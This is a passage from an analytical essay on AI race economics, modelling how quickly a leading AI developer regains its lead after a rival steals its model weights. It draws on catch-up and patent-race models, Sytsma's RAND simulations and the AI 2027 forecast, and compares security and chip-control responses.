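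The recent acceleration is evidence against the highest of these figures. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from speeding up further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace, which rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would prevent such a speedup. Davidson still thinks compute could become a serious bottleneck later, and always found that version of the argument more plausible.

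Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly over the same period, so its experience doesn't show how much a developer with the same model and few chips could achieve. Davidson also suggests that many important algorithms might work only at larger scales, so that researchers couldn't discover or use them until they had more compute. In that case, even a thief with many copies of the stolen model doing research would run short of useful discoveries unless it kept adding chips.

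## Whether a closed gap stays closed

A theft could close the gap permanently in three senses. In the strictest sense, the leader never gets ahead again. In a weaker sense, it gets ahead by too little to matter, which is Aschenbrenner's worry about a lead of one or two months. The lead might also return in full, but only after some decisive point such as a war or the first superhuman AI researcher. If the lead takes two years to return and the decisive point comes after six months, the leader has recovered in the strict sense but did not have its lead when it needed it.

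The recovery formula used so far assumes the thief progresses at a fixed fraction of the leader's pace. In practice, followers learn from the leader, and they have more to learn from it the further behind they are. This makes a large lead harder to keep, but it also makes a small one easier to rebuild.

### A catch-up model

Economists have studied this pattern since *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) proposed a simple model of how new techniques spread. One of its examples was American farming, where better-educated farmers tended to adopt innovations sooner. In the model, the best available technology improves at a steady rate, and users close a fixed share of the remaining gap in each period. They improve quickly when the gap is large and slow down as it narrows, until they improve only as fast as the best technology. The gap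 then stays constant, at a size that doesn't depend on where the users started.

The same idea works for a lead in months. Let f₀ be the follower's unaided pace, meaning the progress it would make without learning anything from the leader, as a fraction of the leader's pace. Let λ be the share of the gap that it closes each month through spillovers such as papers, hiring and distillation. If the lead is G months, then each month it changes by

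(1 − f₀) − λG.

The lead stops changing when the two terms are equal, at G = (1 − f₀)/λ. If a theft reduces it to zero, the lead s months later is

G = (1 − f₀)/λ × (1 − e^(−λs)).

A follower with an unaided pace of 0.3 that closes a tenth of the gap each month normally lags by 0.7/0.1, or seven months. This matches Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese developers.

| Time since the theft | Leader's lead |
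|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4 months | 2.3 months |
| 12 months | 4.9 months |
| 24 months | 6.4 months |

Without spillovers, the leader would have regained its seven-month lead after ten months. With spillovers, it regains half of that lead in about seven months, but the last part returns very slowly.

In this example the gap reopens, but the lead may stay too small to matter, depending on how much the leader needs. If it needs three months to test a dangerous system, it has that much lead less than six months after the theft. If it needs six months, it must wait more than a year and a half. If it needs a year, it would never have had enough time, even without the theft. The timing of the theft relative to the decisive point matters just as much. A theft two years before that point shortens the lead at that point by less than a month, while a theft four months before shortens it by almost five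 months.

A single theft therefore has a lasting effect only if it changes the thief's unaided pace (f₀) or the rate of spillovers (λ), or if the race ends before the lead has returned. Raising f₀ from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce the normal lead from seven months to four, and doubling λ would reduce it to three and a half. A stolen AI researcher could raise f₀, but perhaps only until the leader has built a much better one. If it raised f₀ to 0.6 for one year, the lead would be 2.8 months at the end of that year instead of 4.9, and would then start to climb back towards seven.

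We can't tell from the steady lag of Chinese developers how fast a lead would return, because different combinations of f₀ and λ produce the same lag.

| Follower's unaided pace (f₀) | Share of the gap closed each month (λ) | Normal lead | Lead 12 months after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 7 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.3 | 10% | 7 months | 4.9 months |
| 0.65 | 5% | 7 months | 3.2 months |

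A follower that depends heavily on the leader soon falls behind again after a theft, because once it has caught up, it has little left to copy. A follower that makes most of its own progress stays close for longer. In the ten months after DeepSeek released R1, the American lead grew faster than in any row of the table, but it had shrunk again by July 2026.

### Followers that never settle

The catch-up model assumes that a follower learns faster the further behind it falls. This seems too generous to a very weak follower, which may lack the staff or equipment to use what the leader knows. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares Nelson and Phelps's version of the model with one that limits how fast a follower can learn. If that limit is lower than the difference between the leader's and follower's own rates of progress, the gap grows forever.

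They tested the two versions on productivity data for 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, which favoured the version with a limit. Their estimates implied that a country needed an average of at least 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. That count isn't an independent test of the threshold, because they estimated the threshold from the same data.

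For AI, suppose again that f₀ is 0.3, but that the follower can learn at most half a month's worth of progress from the leader each month. It moves at no more than 0.8 times the leader's pace and falls at least a fifth of a month further behind every month. A theft would bring it level once, but the gap would then grow again without limit. Chinese developers have kept their lag roughly constant, so they appear strong enough to avoid this. A criminal group or a state with no AI industry might not be strong enough.

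### Step by step or in one leap

The catch-up model describes an average and leaves out the moment when a rival takes the lead. Economists who study research races between firms disagree about how that happens. In step-by-step models, a firm that is behind must draw level before it can try to get ahead. In leapfrogging models, it can take the lead directly by inventing something better than the leader's product.

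Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can deter its rivals from competing at all. This depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. An AI leader with a slightly better model in reserve would still have a small head start after a theft. But a government that sees the race as a matter of national security is less likely than a firm to drop out over low expected profits.

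*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries with two firms each. A follower needs one innovation to draw level, however far behind it is, and another to take the lead. Firms typically do the most research when they are level, because getting ahead then frees them from a close competitor. Aghion and colleagues say their main results would hold with only minor changes if a follower's first innovation put it slightly ahead instead of exactly level.

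The closest match to a theft is in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012). When the leader's patent ends in this model, the follower copies its technology and draws level. In the version where patents never expire and followers can catch up in one step, a firm one step ahead makes 0.29 innovations a year and its follower makes 0.22. When the firms are level, each makes 0.35, so one of them takes the lead after about 1.4 years on average. In the model, the old leader is no more likely than the old follower to be the firm that pulls ahead.

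A thief with the leader's weights fits the step-by-step models fairly well. The theft is the step that brings it level with the leader, and its next improvement could then put it ahead. From the outside this might look like leapfrogging, since the thief goes from months behind to in front with only one innovation of its own. Even a thief that innovates half as often as the leader has a one-in-three chance of making the next advance first.

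The models overstate the thief's prospects in two ways, though. In the models, a firm that copies a technology also becomes as good as its rival at developing the next one, but stolen weights come without the leader's chips and most of its know-how. Innovations in the models also happen all at once, with no partial progress beforehand. A real leader may already be months into training its next model when the theft happens, which would put it closer than the thief to the next step.

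Repeated copying has a much larger effect than a single theft. Acemoglu and Akcigit also consider followers that must make up the gap one innovation at a time. In their model, the share of industries that are level at any moment rises from 2% when patents last 50 years on average to 16% when they last nine. The shorter patents also discourage research, and firms one step ahead innovate about 85% less often.

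It is less clear that an AI company would cut its research because it expected thieves to copy the results. Acemoglu and Akcigit note that Microsoft's research spending fell relative to the rest of its sector after the US government began an antitrust case against it in 1998. However, spending by other large technology companies also fell, and Acemoglu and Akcigit acknowledge that the case may not have been the cause. An AI leader in a race with a foreign state might respond to a theft by spending more on research.

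### When catching up becomes impossible

All these models leave out the possibility that being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), adds this possibility to the catch-up idea. It models two blocs of countries that have artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work a person can do. The model tracks the gap between the blocs in how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

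Each gap tends to shrink as ideas spread and the follower invests, but several feedback loops tend to widen it. Good AI may help its owner build still better AI. Wide use provides data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI gets used more. The income from this extra use also pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use.

A simplified version with enough hardware on both sides shows how the outcome depends on the strength of the loops. Let x be the gap in the quality of AI and z the gap in its use, both on a logarithmic scale. Each year they change by

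x: −ax + βz

z: ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves, β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly improvements in the AI increase its use. The first line is the catch-up model with one feedback added. If a and b are positive, both gaps eventually vanish when ab is greater than βρ, and grow for ever when ab is smaller. For example, if a and b are both 0.2, the gaps shrink by about 10% a year when β and ρ are both 0.1, and grow by about 10% a year when β and ρ are both 0.3. If AI research is strongly self-reinforcing, a is negative, and the gap in quality can grow even without the feedback between use and quality.

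Sytsma calls it a decisive economic advantage when the gaps keep growing. The follower may still improve, but the leader's advantage grows faster than the follower can add resources. A hardware shortage slows the growth of the gaps but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips, the shortage holds back the follower more than the leader.

Nobody knows how strong these loops are, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The simulations that reached this 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to do so, and AI research was self-reinforcing in 96% of them.

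Those shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the self-reinforcement of AI research evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made it positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. A range with fewer positive values would have produced far fewer extreme cases. Sytsma also assumes that a follower's ability to catch up doesn't increase as it falls further behind. He notes that if it did, a gap that grows without limit in the model might instead stop growing at some very large size.

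Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The most effective policy restricted the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which weakened several feedback loops at once. The table shows how often this policy prevented a 100-fold gap.

| Cause of the growing gap | Weak restrictions | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing AI research | 3% | 6% | 12% |
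| Other feedback loops | 30% | 68% | 93% |

When AI research was self-reinforcing, even strong restrictions usually came too late. When applied earlier, they worked about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the cases with self-reinforcing research better than the others, where the restrictions' strength made a great difference even at the fivefold point.

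### A theft before or after that point

Sytsma doesn't model theft, but the equations suggest its effect. Stealing the leader's best model would set the gap in quality, x, to zero and leave the gap in use, z, unchanged. The leader's wider use of AI would then start to reopen the gap in quality.

In the example where the gaps grow by 10% a year, if both are the same size when the theft happens, they return to that size after about seven years and then keep growing. In the example where the gaps shrink, the two sides would have converged anyway, and the theft makes this happen about seven years sooner. The seven-year figure comes from invented numbers, but more generally, a theft moves the two sides closer together without changing whether the gap tends to grow or shrink.

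In Sytsma's simulations, lengthening the leader's initial head start from three months to 24 raised the share of cases that ended in a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, assuming investment responds quickly. The share in which the gaps closed stayed at about 20%. A theft that shortens the leader's head start should therefore make an eventual gap smaller, but would rarely prevent one.

The exception is a theft that changes the feedback. Sytsma bases the highest value for self-reinforcement on a case in which only the leader has automated AI research. A thief with a copy of the leader's automated researcher would end that monopoly. For example, if b is 0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps eventually grow by about 13% a year when the monopoly makes a equal to −0.1, but shrink if the theft raises a to 0.2. Stealing an automated researcher early could therefore have a permanent effect that stealing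 an ordinary model would not.

This may overstate what the thief gains. The thief's shortage of chips could let the leader keep its advantage in AI research, and the leader could regain its monopoly by building a better AI researcher. Both problems get worse with time. A leader that is already five times as rich can afford far more hardware, and a thief that steals its model at that stage may have too few chips to make much use of it.

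The gaps Sytsma describes take years to develop and concern whole economies. A race between two AI developers could be over before most of these loops have had much effect. Sytsma also assumes that both sides can control their AI. Even a decisive economic advantage, Sytsma adds, need not be permanent, since conditions can change.

### How the two sides respond

If the theft became known, both sides would probably respond in ways that change the race. The leader can tighten its security, its government can restrict the thief's access to chips, and either side can pool its computing power. The catch-up model gives a rough estimate of how each response would affect the lead. If the leader's pace changes from 1 to u, the lead settles at (u − f₀)/λ, in months of the leader's usual progress. The changes in the table are invented.

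| Response | Leader's pace (u) | Thief's unaided pace (f₀) | Spillovers (λ) | Lead settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 7 months |
| Tighter security at a low cost to research | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 7.5 months |
| Tighter security at a high cost to research | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 5 months |
| Stricter chip controls | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 8 months |
| The thief pools its chips | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 5 months |
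| Both sides pool their chips | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 8 months |

Security has the most uncertain effect because it can slow the leader as well as the thief. In this example, a measure that slows the leader by 10% is worthwhile only if it reduces spillovers by at least a seventh.

But security can also prevent the next theft, which is a much larger benefit. If the thief stole the leader's newest model every 12 months, the lead would never exceed 4.9 months and would average 2.9 months. The leader could give up about 40% of its research pace to stop these thefts completely and still have as large a lead on average. Repeated thefts could keep the gap nearly closed for years, but a single theft can do that only if it changes the thief's pace.

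There is little evidence on how much strict security slows AI research. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 shows that responding to a security failure can delay a leader, but the pause was temporary and affected only part of its research. The lasting slowdown would come from keeping researchers apart, because fewer of them could learn from each other's results or notice each other's mistakes.

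Dean expects this separation to be extensive. In the forecast for *AI 2027*, about 2,000 employees of the leading American company have access to its most important recent secrets in 2026. After the theft of its model, the number falls to 200 and then to about 100 by the end of 2027. Dean thinks the company can do this partly because AI has taken over much of the research by then. If so, strict security would hinder a highly automated company less than one that still depends on hundreds of people sharing ideas.

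Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights. Dean assumes that stealing the weights means copying about two terabytes, but that a month's most valuable insights could fit into a kilobyte, which an employee could memorise. Limits on the data that leaves a data centre could therefore stop a second theft of weights but do little to reduce spillovers. Restrictions on distillation might reduce them more, with less disruption to the leader's own research. If a complete block on distillation doubled the Chinese lag from about four and a half months to nine, in line with the DeepSeek researchers' estimate, that would amount to halving λ.

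The thief would have to protect itself too. Dean expects China to isolate and monitor its researchers after its success, because it fears American sabotage and now has more to lose. This would slow China's research as well, so the leader's security measures might shrink its lead by less than the table suggests. In the forecast, China reaches the highest level of security a few months before the United States, because it has already brought its researchers and chips to one place.

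Timing also limits what the responses can achieve. Dean expects the US government to discover the theft within a month, but reaching the highest level of security would take a year. During that year, the leader in the example would regain 4.9 months of its seven-month lead if the thief did not break in again. Stricter export controls also work slowly, because they restrict new chips and leave the thief with those it already has. Pooling existing chips is probably the fastest response for either side, and a thief that planned the theft could have pooled its own beforehand.
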